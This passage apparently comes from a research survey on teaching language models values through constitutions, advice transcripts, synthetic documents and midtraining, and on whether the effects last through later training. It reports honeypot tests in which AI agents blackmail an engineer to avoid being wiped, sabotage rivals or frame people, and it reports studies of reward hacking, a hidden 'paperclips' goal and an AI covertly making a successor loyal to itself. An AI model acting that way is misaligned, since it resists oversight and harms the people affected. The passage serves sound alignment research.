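Statements of identity ("I am risk-averse") worked better than procedures ("Whenever a decision touches the resources under my control...") on all four models, and adding worked examples to the constitution usually made the results worse. Training also made all four models more inclined toward immediate rewards, a preference the constitution did not specify.

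### Good conduct with and without reasons

Anthropic's experiments test values in situations with more at stake. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tried to stop Claude from misbehaving in three honeypot evaluations. In the best known, an AI agent reading a company's email learns that an engineer is about to wipe the agent and is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose the affair. The other two tempt the agent to sabotage a rival's research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across the three.

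Anthropic had trained Claude 4 for safety almost entirely on ordinary chats without tools. The researchers think that in unfamiliar agentic scenarios, the model therefore relied on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in stories.

The researchers first tried training on similar situations. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios that gave an AI agent a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and collected the model's own responses. A language model instructed to look for misconduct removed every transcript in which the agent took the unethical option. Supervised training on the remaining 10,000 or so transcripts, about 30 million tokens, reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%.

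That is a small improvement for data so close to the test, and a rough calculation suggests why. If Claude also misbehaved in 22% of the new scenarios, a transcript of good conduct shows it doing what it would have done 78% of the time anyway. At the start of training, the choice of action then adds −log 0.78, or about 0.25, to the supervised loss for a transcript of around 3,000 tokens. The rest of the loss comes from wording the model already tends to produce, from which it learns almost nothing on average.

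The researchers then added instructions to the system prompt while collecting responses and removed them before training. The most effective version told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, acknowledge uncertainty, act openly within established rules and leave final decisions to humans. The filter again kept only transcripts in which the agent behaved well, but more of them now discussed the ethics of the situation. Misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with about 85 million tokens of such data.

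Two published excerpts illustrate the difference. In one, written without the extra instructions, an agent that assesses damage to ships refuses to sabotage a competing system, but it reasons mostly about the competitor's safety record and its own goals. In the other, an agent writes that changing performance data would be falsification, that comparing systems with such different workloads is unfair, and that it should document the problem and raise it through proper channels. Both agents behave well, but only the second gives reasons that would apply in many other situations.

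Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model learns more from admirable reasoning than from good actions alone. "Reasoning" here means the explanation in the visible response, because they turned off the model's private reasoning step in these datasets. The amount of data did not cause the difference between reasoning and actions, since the results were similar when they cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts. However, the 3% figure comes from the best of several instructions, and the instructions changed other things besides the reasons. They also produced text that the model would rarely have written by itself, and supervised training has a larger effect on such text whatever its subject. A comparison with equally unfamiliar responses that contained no ethical reasoning would separate the effect of the reasoning from the effect of unfamiliarity.

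### Advice to people in dilemmas

Training on near copies of a test can lower a model's misbehaviour score on that test without changing its behaviour much elsewhere. Training on the honeypot data did not reduce misbehaviour on a broader, held-out automated assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such data before release, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved in less familiar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

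Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which the person faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. In one transcript, a security architect for a power grid asks how far to raise the limit on automated defences, which need human approval before they affect more than 10% of the network. Attackers are exploiting the delay this causes. Claude declines to name a number, saying the choice belongs with operations staff, executives and perhaps regulators. It suggests finding out why an earlier automated response caused a blackout, letting reversible measures run automatically, and speeding up approvals. Like the two-sided reply to the woman, this answer helps the person without making the decision for them.

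Claude produced this data in six steps:

1. It divided the constitution into sections.
2. It invented situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem.
3. It drafted the system prompt and the user's message.
4. It reviewed and rewrote them, for instance to remove details that real users seldom give.
5. It answered with an added instruction to follow the constitution.
6. It reread the whole conversation next to the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better.

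Three million tokens of this advice reduced misbehaviour in the honeypots about as much as 85 million tokens of honeypot transcripts. The advice-trained model also had the best overall misalignment score on the broader assessment. Since no advice transcript puts the AI itself under threat or asks it to act alone, the model must have generalised from how it told others to behave.

Leaving out step 4 raised the misbehaviour rate from about 1% to 2%, which is within the margin of error. Leaving out step 6 raised it to 19%, close to the original 22%. The unrevised answers already came from a model instructed to follow the constitution, so an instruction was not enough here, although it had been enough to reach 3% with honeypot transcripts. The advice resembles the test much less than those transcripts do, and there was far less of it, so each answer may have to express the values more clearly.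 The researchers expect that newer models can combine some of the steps.

A later experiment casts some doubt on how widely reasons help. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions with the same five rules. One gave no reasons, one said that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and one derived four of the rules from the fifth, a preference for American interests. The training used compliant answers and reasoning that the model had produced with the constitution in its prompt, along with synthetic documents and reinforcement learning with a judge that rewarded compliance. The three versions differed little, even under later training that rewarded breaking the rules. On honeypots like Anthropic's, two of them misbehaved somewhat more often than the original model, and the third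 about as often.

This is a narrow test of reasons, because protecting America's lead in AI is a strange reason to avoid harm. Khursheed and colleagues varied the reasons in the constitution, whereas the Claude experiments varied the reasoning in the replies. They also filtered the replies, while Kutasov and colleagues rewrote them, so their weak result on the honeypots may have the same cause as the 19% in the Claude experiment. The two projects differed in their models and in several training stages, so the comparison can't settle the matter.

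### Filtering with a reward model

Another result from the honeypot experiments bears directly on the information-loss claim. Kutasov and colleagues tried filtering the transcripts by the score of the reward model that Anthropic used in reinforcement learning, instead of with a judge told to look for misconduct. Training on the transcripts the reward model scored highly worked even less well than training on those the judge selected, which gave the reduction from 22% to 15%. They think the reward model, like Claude at the time, was poor at recognising good conduct in these scenarios.

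Filtering multiplies the odds of good conduct in the data by the pass rate of good transcripts divided by that of bad ones, much as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty multiplies the odds by exp((r₁ − r₂)/β). Suppose 78% of the unfiltered transcripts show good conduct. A reward model that can't tell good from bad might pass half of each, which would leave the share at 78%. A judge that passes every good transcript and rejects 19 out of 20 bad ones would raise it to 98.6%.

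In this case, a production reward model seems to have missed an important value distinction, whether an agent resorts to blackmail or sabotage, but the policy learned it from conversation data. The missing information came from text that people had written: the judge's instructions, the additions to the system prompt and, for the advice data, the constitution. In terms of the data-processing bound, the transcripts carried information about people's values that the reward model did not.

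There is less evidence for the reward model's part in this than for the rest. Kutasov and colleagues give no misbehaviour rate for the model trained on the reward model's selection, and they don't report how the reward model scored good and bad transcripts. It may have detected misconduct but given more weight to something else, such as polish or progress towards the assigned goal. The effect on a policy trained on its scores would be similar to that of failing to detect misconduct, but the remedy might be different.

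The filtering experiment also used only supervised training, so it didn't test whether the policy would keep its new behaviour while the same reward model scored its replies. Kutasov and colleagues ran separate reinforcement learning experiments after training on constitutional documents and conversations. They also report that reinforcement learning on the honeypot prompts, with rewards for good conduct, had similar effects to supervised training on them. A better reward could therefore have taught this distinction too.

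## Synthetic documents that describe how the model should behave

Character training data shows an assistant replying to someone, whereas a synthetic document describes the assistant from the outside. To teach a model to give two-sided advice this way, a developer could generate a magazine feature about families who consult chatbots. In it, a daughter recalls that the assistant set out both options for her father's care and left the choice to her, and one of the assistant's makers explains why they wanted it to respond that way.

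### Writing and checking the documents

The main difficulty is generating hundreds of millions of tokens with a language model without too much repetition. To avoid this, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude list about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and split them into several thousand subtypes, such as a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI progress. Claude then drafted several documents for each subtype in a single session, which makes them less likely to repeat each other. A fresh instance of Claude checked every draft against the constitution and rewrote it where necessary. Finally, Claude scored the results so that the researchers could discard the weak ones.

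Claude's instructions called for some documents to criticise the constitution, because the researchers wanted a range of tones. But any words attributed to Claude had to fit the constitution, since a bad example might teach the model that it behaves that way. The documents could not include dates, experts' names or invented facts about the outside world, which the model might later repeat as true. The instructions also banned the names Chen, Johnson and Sarah to avoid repetition.

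Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, used a much simpler method to teach compassion for animals. They filled in a template at random from lists of 50 institutions, 40 subject areas, 8 kinds of document and 7 styles of reasoning, which allows 112,000 combinations. A small Gemini model then wrote 2,500 documents from the filled-in templates. The subjects varied, but the documents deliberately repeated phrases such as "sentient beings" to strengthen the association. One version of the template included the claim that recent Berkeley research had found that helpful, harmless and honest AI systems naturally develop empathy for non-human entities. Anthropic's rules would have excluded such a claim about a real university.

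Near-copies are fairly easy to remove. Google DeepMind's interpretability team generated documents and conversations to teach Gemini 3 Flash a set of good traits, and dropped items whose embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning) were too similar. Faults shared by thousands of otherwise different texts are harder to spot. For example, the team wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was vague, and each training example showed it doing so sensibly. But the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when asked what 1 + 1 is. If nearly every example has the form "in situation X, show trait Y", a model can lower its loss by learning to show Y everywhere.

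To find such patterns before training, the team had a language model read batches of the data and list recurring features. They kept the features that appeared in more than one batch and counted how often each occurred in a larger sample. They found a stock plot in their documents, in which a character criticises Gemini and then suddenly realises that Gemini was right. The team thinks this plot muddled the training signal, presumably because each such document also argues against the trait.

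Removing a pattern from the data has a limited effect on the model. When the team filtered out chat replies that opened by validating the user's feelings, the share of the model's own replies that opened this way fell only from 26% to 20%. The model can still infer the pattern from the remaining data, as it can when demonstrations of a bad value are deleted.

### Mixing and timing

Developers often dilute synthetic documents with ordinary text. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used synthetic documents to implant false facts in models and tested how firmly the models held them. They mixed 40,000 synthetic documents with 40,000 web pages, put a tag in front of each synthetic document and left the tag out of the loss. Without the web pages and tags, the model tended to bring up the implanted fact in reply to unrelated questions. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*,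 Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) used the same one-to-one ratio, with ordinary text from the Olmo 3 project. Much as in PPO-ptx, the ordinary text is meant to limit changes to the model's behaviour on everything else.

Developers usually train on the documents before chat training. One reason is that a base model has already learned many facts from articles and books, so Kutasov and colleagues expect it to learn new ones most easily in that form. Chat data mostly teaches the model how to use what it knows. Another reason is that the documents can link traits. If they portray an assistant that leaves decisions to the user, admits uncertainty and accepts correction, later chat examples of one trait may bring out the others.

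Training on the documents before chat training may also protect the model's chat skills. Google DeepMind's team found that training on documents often damaged a model's abilities, and suspects that starting from a pretrained model helped because it had no chat skills to lose yet. Slocum and colleagues, however, used models that had already been through chat training, as did Brazilek and Tidmarsh in their main comparison.

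### What a model expects of an AI

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for Claude 4's blackmail. Its safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, some other part of its training might have generalised badly, or the safety training might not have covered such situations, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They think the third is largely responsible, because the safety training had mostly covered ordinary chats. In their view, Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it based on other stories about AIs.

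Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, develop this idea into a general account. A pretrained model can write the words of many characters, real and fictional, and chat training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. One way to write this down is

π(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) · π(y | x, c),

where the sum runs over characters c. Training on a reply y to a prompt x then raises the weight of the characters who would say y.

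Training data can fit two characters equally well, just as it can fit two motives. A character who is decent in every situation and one who is polite in chat but ruthless when threatened give identical answers to ordinary chat prompts, so chat training gives no reason to change the odds between them. Stories about decent AIs could shift those odds toward the decent character before chat training begins. As with motives, a real network may not follow this arithmetic, and Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is.

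When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, it wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from stories of AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's later training rewarded that goal. In another experiment they cite, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

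In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues tested whether descriptions can also change a model's behavior. They generated two sets of documents that discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it. The first set described Claude as never reward hacking, and the second described it as often doing so. In the largest model in their series, the first set lowered the reward-hacking rate from 4.7% to 3.5%, and the second raised it to 9.1%. In a Haiku model (one of the smaller Claude models), the rate fell from 4.1% to 2.9% with the first set and rose to 7.2% with the second. However, one model in the series did not get worse with the second set, and another did not improve with the first.

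As a side effect, the good documents made the largest model reason about maximising its reward more often, in 2.2% of cases instead of 0.5%. Hu and colleagues think this happened because some of the documents argued that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward. The model seems to have learned from this argument as well as from the behaviour it supported.

Kutasov and colleagues tested their explanation of the blackmail in two ways, first by changing the AI's name in a scenario that tempts it to sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI was not called Claude, as expected if safety training had tied good conduct mainly to that name. But it still misbehaved quite often when the AI was called Claude. The model may also have treated the renamed AI as a character in a story, in which case its choices are weaker evidence of what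 it would do as itself.

In a second, more direct test, Anthropic gave a base model 14 million tokens of plainly fictional stories about AIs that act in line with the constitution, followed by generic chat training. Another copy got only the chat training. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less, even though the stories were not about blackmail or anything like the honeypots. The rewritten public-domain stories in an earlier midtraining experiment had worked poorly by comparison. A model with the constitution in its prompt generated Anthropic's stories, so they may have expressed the intended values more clearly.

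The idea that models might learn to behave badly from text about bad AI predates these experiments. In 2025, *self fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our ai* warned that a model trained to predict posts about badly motivated AIs could become more likely to adopt bad goals, and called for experiments. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that influences other than pretraining mostly determine a model's alignment. It notes that Claude 4 mostly behaves like the helpful assistant it was trained to be, not like the Terminator.

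That is a fair description of Claude 4 in ordinary chats, which its safety training covered well. But the hypothesis is about situations that safety training hardly covers, and in those the same models sometimes resorted to blackmail. The results of OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, because after reasoning training, models scored similarly on chat and agentic tests whether they had been trained on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs.

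### Constitution documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues then wrote documents about the constitution. Their models had much less chat training than a released Claude, and without the documents the blackmail rate was 65%. Claude Sonnet 4's 22%, by contrast, is an average over three honeypots. A large set of constitution documents that emphasized positive stories reduced the rate to 19%. A related dataset of over 300 million tokens reduced it from over 60% to 25%, and adding documents kept lowering the rate up to the largest size tested, about 350 million tokens.

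The most effective documents imitated real web text or discussed the constitution freely, as a student might in a report on their country's constitution. Documents that simply described Claude, or AIs in general, as following the constitution were less effective, as were documents stating that an AI which follows it in one respect follows it in the rest. The researchers think free discussion works better because it lets the model explore the details instead of reading them as orders.

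About 12,000 of the stories, totaling about 30 million tokens, portrayed good "mental health". Their characters set boundaries, handled self-criticism and stayed calm in difficult conversations, and the narration described their thoughts and feelings. Adding these stories to the other documents cut blackmail and other misconduct in the honeypots by a factor of 1.3 to 3, although many of the stories only depicted a hard conversation with a user. The researchers don't know whether the psychological theme matters or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would have the same effect. They also report no comparison with the same amount of extra text on a neutral subject.

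Documents look like an inefficient way to prevent blackmail. Training on three million tokens of advice to people in dilemmas cut Claude Sonnet 4's misbehaviour to about 1%, whereas training on a hundred times as much text in document form still left a blackmail rate of 25%. The comparison is rough because the two experiments started from different models and used different averages. The documents were also meant to teach the whole constitution, not just to prevent blackmail.

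To separate the effect of format from that of content, the researchers converted each set of documents into chats. Claude wrote a user question for each document, and a lightly rephrased version of the document became the answer. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it than models trained on the chats. They did only slightly better on open-ended questions.

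Kutasov and colleagues think that when a model is trained on chats in which the assistant states unfamiliar facts, it may learn the facts but may also learn that the assistant makes things up on this subject. Training on an article about the assistant doesn't have the second effect. This supports their claim that documents are better for teaching knowledge. However, they give no blackmail rates for the models trained on chats, so the comparison doesn't show that documents change behavior more than chats do.

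After training on the documents, the model answered differently when asked "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". The gap remained when the chat data included excellent answers in line with the constitution, and the researchers also found it in Claude Opus 4.5. They conclude that the model is still not fully attached to the Claude persona. In terms of the mixture formula, the documents may have taught the model how Claude behaves without giving Claude enough weight when the model gives its own views.

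### Gemini 3 Flash

Google DeepMind's team followed a similar approach, building on an earlier method called model spec midtraining. The team started with a short list of traits and produced documents, such as Reddit threads, emails and research papers, that described a world in which Gemini has those traits. It also produced conversations in which an assistant acts on them, mostly while giving advice on difficult problems.

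They then tested Gemini in situations unlike the training data. In one, it played a therapist whose client tried to get it to confirm a delusion. In others, it could break a rule to meet a target, or it faced a threat to its autonomy while handling email. An auditing model also tried to get Gemini to violate specific traits over five turns, deciding before each turn whether to escalate, ease off or change tactics.

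The chat data improved results on all of these tests, though sometimes only mildly. The documents were less reliable, but they helped on most of the tests and often added to the benefit of the chat data. One advantage of the documents is that they don't teach the model the stock openings and formatting habits that come with synthetic replies.

Even this took many weeks of staff time. Early training runs on the documents produced no improvement and often caused severe losses of ability. Such losses can also distort the safety tests, because a model that can no longer use tools cannot use them to do harm, and it may give a false reason for not using them that looks like a principled refusal. The team saw no significant loss of ability in the final versions. Mixing the synthetic chats with ordinary chat data helped, whereas training on synthetic chats alone at the end was more likely to cause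 strange behaviour.

The team also compared the document sets that failed with those that worked. For the successful ones, a model decided three things before writing: which trait the document would show, what Gemini would do as a result, and how readers would learn why. For example, a character might quote Gemini's explanation, or the consequences of its action might make the reason obvious. Each draft was then severely criticised and, ideally, rewritten from scratch. The list of traits had also been expanded to explain how to weigh them against each other and when not to follow them.

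The team did not test these changes separately, so some may be unnecessary. It advises developers on a budget to save their best model for critique and rewriting. This matches Anthropic's experience with the advice data, where leaving out the final rewrite removed most of the benefit.

### Compassion for animals

Brazilek and Tidmarsh chose animal welfare partly because ordinary alignment training does little to address it, which makes the effect of new data easier to see. They trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model on roughly 3,000 documents and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. Both copies then received ordinary instruction training unrelated to animals.

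Their test, ANIMA, has 26 questions on subjects such as farming, urban planning and fictional species. A language model judges each answer on up to 13 criteria, such as whether it mentions serious harm to animals when the question doesn't raise it. Answers that refuse to discuss the subject score badly. The table shows the average scores.

| Unrelated training examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
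|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The document-trained model's lead shrank from 36 points to 6 and then to half a point, which was no longer statistically significant. This does not prove that the compassion had disappeared, because the other model's score rose by 11 points during training that never mentioned animals. The score must therefore depend on more than the compassion data. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that the format of their questions and answers had held the other model's score down at first. A third copy of the model, given only the ordinary training, would have shown how much of either final score was due to the animal data.

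The initial lead is also hard to interpret. The model trained on documents learned from 5.12 million tokens about compassion, about 27 times as many as the 0.19 million for the model trained on conversations. The documents were longer, and the loss for the conversations covered only the assistant's replies. The result therefore compares two training recipes more than two formats.

The judge is another possible source of bias, since the same Gemini model wrote the documents and marked the answers. In a separate comparison, documents written by Gemini led to a score of 46.7%, compared with 37.3% for documents written by Grok models and 38.4% for those by Claude models, all from the same template. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that Gemini's documents were better. The gap could also appear if the judge gives higher marks to answers in its own style, and they had not yet checked its marks against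 human experts' marks.

Two further results are more encouraging. Documents that described AI assistants as compassionate raised ANIMA scores more than documents that discussed animal welfare without mentioning AI. This fits the hypothesis that a model's expectations about AIs affect how it behaves. Models trained on the animal documents were also more compassionate towards people, whom the documents never mentioned, than models trained on a control set about urban density. This advantage remained after some ordinary instruction training.

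### Reciting values and acting on them

A model trained on such documents might learn to repeat the values they describe when asked, but otherwise behave as before. Slocum and colleagues tested for this kind of shallow learning using false facts. They taught a Llama model that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, then gave it tasks in which the temperature mattered only indirectly, such as writing software for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. Across 24 false facts, the documents usually changed the model's work on such tasks as well as its direct answers. Most of the beliefs also persisted when the model debated another model and when it was warned that its training had included something false.

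The exceptions were facts that contradict basic knowledge. A model that had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law used it in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to find the errors in a text, so a model can hold a belief in one setting and not in another. Slocum and colleagues warn that they tested isolated facts, not values. A model that believes the oven should be at 450°F has no reason to write 350°F in a recipe, but a model can learn what Claude values and still be inclined to act differently.

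Kutasov and colleagues found that, across many experimental models, those that recalled the constitution better also did better on open-ended questions and on the blackmail test. They conclude that the models had at least partly internalised the content. But the models also differed in the number and kinds of documents they were trained on. More documents could have improved recall and behaviour separately, so the correlation doesn't show that one leads to the other. In the same project, later reinforcement learning improved recall without improving the open-ended answers.

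The fall in the blackmail rate is better evidence that the model was not merely reciting. The constitution does not describe the blackmail scenario and the stories did not target it, so the model had no answer to recite. But the rate may have fallen because the documents helped the model notice that it was being tested, a concern OpenAI raises about such training in general.

Google DeepMind found that models could learn to name the intended traits without reliably showing them. Its recall test used abstract questions, such as which three values are important, and scored how well each answer matched the list of traits. Training on documents improved these scores much more than training on chat data did. Yet the early models trained on documents did not reliably show the traits in conversation, and behaviour improved only after the team had improved its data. Relying on the recall test alone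 would have meant declaring success too early. Baines and colleagues likewise produced two models that recited a charter about equally well but chose very differently when following it cost money.

Resisting pressure from a user or a competing goal is a harder test of a model's values than answering questions about them. Cho and colleagues' *Constitutional Midtraining* (2026) trained models on documents about a constitution. According to Baines and colleagues, it found benefits in several settings, but the effects were weaker when the models had to resist active pressure or handle a conflict after supervised fine-tuning. A model would probably show this pattern whether it had learned mainly to talk about its values or held them sincerely but weakly.

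The two-sided habit needs the same kind of test. Asking a model what a good assistant does when someone faces a family decision measures only recall. A better test is to send it the woman's message, which asks only to hear that she is right, and then several more pressing it to agree. Google DeepMind's team found that some failures, such as a model changing its mind whenever the user pushes back, are almost impossible to see in a single exchange.

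## Whether the effects survive later training and reinforcement learning

Many tests so far took place soon after a model had learned from the value data. A released model goes through much more training, during which the effect could fade, last or grow. To find out which happens, researchers need to take two models that differ only in the value data, give both the same later training, and test them before and after it.

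Suppose training on a set of documents raises a model's share of two-sided replies from 50% to 80%, and the share is 78% after reinforcement learning. If a baseline model that went through the same reinforcement learning but was not trained on the documents is still at 50%, nearly all of the effect has lasted. If the baseline has also risen to 78%, reinforcement learning would have produced the same result without the documents.

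Whether an effect appears to survive later training also depends on the scale used to measure it. For example, a baseline might misbehave in 45% of test cases and a model trained on good documents in 9%. If later training divides the odds of misbehaviour by ten in both, the rates fall to about 7.5% and 1%, and the gap shrinks from 36 percentage points to less than 7. But the baseline's odds of misbehaving are still about eight times the other model's, as before. A smaller gap in percentage points can therefore mean that the effect has faded or that both models have improved.

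### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues give a reason to expect such effects to fade. In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), they argue that a little further training tends to push a fine-tuned model back towards its pretrained behaviour, a tendency they call elasticity.

They treat a language model as a program for compressing its training data, because predicting text well and compressing it well amount to the same task. Suppose the model has learned from a large dataset D₁, such as pretraining text, and a much smaller one D₂, such as alignment data. When a small amount of new data arrives, the model's fit to each old dataset gets worse. Ji and colleagues derive that, up to a constant factor,

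|D₁| · ΔKL₁ ≈ |D₂| · ΔKL₂,

where ΔKL is the increase in the divergence between the model's distribution and the dataset's. If D₁ has 500 billion tokens and D₂ has 500 million, the fit to D₂ worsens about a thousand times as fast. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

In one set of experiments, Ji and colleagues split a fine-tuning dataset into three parts, saved a checkpoint after each and trained the checkpoints on one another's replies. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's replies always gave a lower loss than the reverse. For one pair of Llama 2 7B checkpoints fine-tuned on Alpaca, the losses were 0.16 and 0.20 respectively. They conclude that returning a model to an earlier state is easier than moving it to a later one, though the loss also depends on how predictable each checkpoint's replies are.

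In another set of experiments, the researchers fine-tuned models on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on up to 2,000 negative or unsafe ones. Models trained on more positive or safe examples started out better but deteriorated faster and ended up worse. The initial drop was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

These experiments used later data that directly opposed the earlier data, so they provide little evidence about later training on unrelated subjects. The theorem also treats all the data as one pool, so it doesn't account for the order of training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) adds that examples are most likely to trigger a reversion when their targets differ most from what the aligned model would predict. If so, the content of the later data matters as well as the amount.

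It is also unclear whether elasticity implies that the effects of training on synthetic documents will last. The documents resemble pretraining text, which suggests the effects should persist, but they make up a small dataset, which suggests later training should erase them.

### Supervised training and DPO

*Alignment Pretraining* tested whether such documents have a lasting effect by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. For two of the four main models, synthetic documents about AI made up about 1% of the training text. One model's documents described AIs behaving well in high-stakes situations, and the other's described AIs behaving badly. The third and fourth models had no synthetic documents, and the fourth also had most mentions of AI removed from its web text.

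The test had 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad option. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either make it share the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The researchers had used 2,671 of the questions to generate the synthetic documents, producing nearly 3,000 of each kind per question. They generated no documents from the other 1,503 questions, which came from a textbook.

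The good examples lowered the rate of bad choices from 45% to 9% on the questions with matching documents. The rate also fell from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions, so the model had not simply memorised answers. Removing mentions of AI lowered the rates less, to 31% and 22% respectively.

All the models then received the same supervised training on 2.15 million conversations and the same DPO on more than 250,000 preference pairs. The table shows how often they chose the bad option on the questions with matching documents. In the last column, the models had a system prompt describing them as helpful, honest and harmless assistants. Some extra models got their synthetic documents only during midtraining, or only in a final, half-synthetic billion tokens of pretraining.

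| Synthetic documents | Before SFT and DPO | After, no system prompt | After, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| None, AI text removed | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Good AIs, throughout | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Good AIs, midtraining only | 6% | 24% | 14% |
| Good AIs, final billion tokens | 1% | 15% | 9% |
| Bad AIs, throughout | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Bad AIs, midtraining only | 67% | 45% | 42% |
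| Bad AIs, final billion tokens | 74% | 46% | 43% |

With the system prompt, the model trained on good examples throughout chose badly 9% of the time and the baseline 34%. The gap had shrunk from 36 points to 24, so most of it remained. The baseline's odds of choosing badly had been eight times the other model's and were now about five times.

Late documents changed the models most at first, even though there were only a tenth as many of them. Elasticity, which relies on dataset size alone, does not easily explain this. The good examples in the final billion tokens also lost more of their effect, with bad choices rising from 1% to 15% without a system prompt. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), a separate study of refusals and other safety data, found that base models were safest under ordinary use when the intervention began in the middle of pretraining.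 So the best time to add the data may depend on what it teaches and on whether researchers test the model before or after chat training.

The model trained on bad examples throughout started out worse than the baseline, at 51%, but unexpectedly did better after supervised training and DPO, at 27% against 35%. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may help a model represent it clearly, which would make it easier for later training to suppress. But the models trained on bad examples only late in pretraining remained worse than the baseline. The model trained on them throughout had also improved suddenly early in midtraining, while its training data still included text about bad AIs, and the researchers have no clear explanation. They trained only one model per condition, so chance may have played a part.

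Good examples may also matter less when the rest of the training is stronger. The released 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 2 and Olmo 3 were trained with more data and additional stages, but without any of these documents. With the same system prompt, they chose badly 8% and 13% of the time, respectively.

*Alignment Pretraining* found that the effect can last through supervised training and DPO. It did not include reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own replies and can change it in other ways.

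### Reasoning training without safety data

OpenAI used documents from the same collection and added reinforcement learning. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) about well-behaved AIs, another on the same number of documents about badly behaved AIs, and a third on neither set.

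All three copies then went through supervised training and RLVR on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training because it could have masked or strengthened the effect of the documents.

On the multiple-choice questions from *Alignment Pretraining*, the copy trained on good examples did best and the one trained on bad examples did worst. Compared with the original study, the differences were smaller and all three copies chose well more often.

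The researchers also ran seven chat tests, including tests of deception in real ChatGPT conversations and compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models. The two document-trained copies scored about the same on five of them. The copy trained on good examples did better on a blackmail test but worse on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. Both copies did at least as well as the baseline on every chat test. OpenAI suggests that training on either kind of document about AI misconduct may make the subject more salient to a model. On agentic tests, such as coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

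These results could mean that the documents changed behaviour in chats and agentic tasks until reasoning training removed the effect, or that they never changed it much. The post supports both explanations to some extent, since it reports that the effects tended to disappear with reasoning training and that the documents did not generalise to more realistic tests. A developer could repeat the documents during later training if the effect faded, but would need better documents if they never affected realistic behaviour.

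Reasoning training with reinforcement learning also improved scores on six of the seven chat tests, although its rewards measured problem solving rather than chat. In Olmo 3, this kind of training barely changed the model's values. A value that the reward ignores may therefore stay the same, but this isn't guaranteed.

*Alignment Pretraining* includes a related test without reinforcement learning. The researchers trained their finished chat models on another 728 million tokens of Python exercises and multiple-choice questions. Elasticity should have moved the models back towards their pretrained behaviour, but their rates of bad choices stayed close to their levels after DPO. The training was not entirely neutral, because the models had already seen the multiple-choice questions in midtraining.

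Later training on some subjects may erode these effects more than training on others. In earlier work, unrelated training had eroded the advantage of documents about compassion for animals. *Helpfulness Hurts* (Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) started with a Llama model trained on such documents, then trained some copies to be helpful and others to write code. The table shows the copies' scores on the English questions of the animal-compassion test, where the model started at 60%.

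| Later training | Helpfulness data | Coding data |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 5,000 examples | 36% | 65% |
| GRPO, 1,500 prompts | 15% | 30% |

Seawell and colleagues think that helpfulness training interferes more because it deals with opinions and ethical questions, as the compassion documents do. The reward model for helpfulness may also have penalised answers that mentioned animal welfare unprompted. But the two GRPO runs used different reward models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of subject matter.

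The study also had no copy of the model trained without the compassion documents, so the scores don't show how much of the documents' effect remained. The models may simply have become worse at answering questions. After supervised helpfulness training, the score on the test's control questions fell from 56% to 22%. Both GRPO models also scored below 30% on a separate test of moral reasoning, where the supervised models scored just over 50%. On that same test, the gap between the supervised models was 25.5 points in one run on 67 English questions and 2.8 points in another, so the smaller differences in this study deserve little weight.

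### Reinforcement learning for harmlessness

The most encouraging result comes from Anthropic, where the reward favoured the same values as the documents. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model:

1. The baseline had supervised training on generic chats and agentic tasks, mostly harmless uses such as coding and mathematics.
2. The second version learned from documents about the constitution and then from the same generic data.
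3. The third learned from the documents and then from carefully written chats about avoiding harm.
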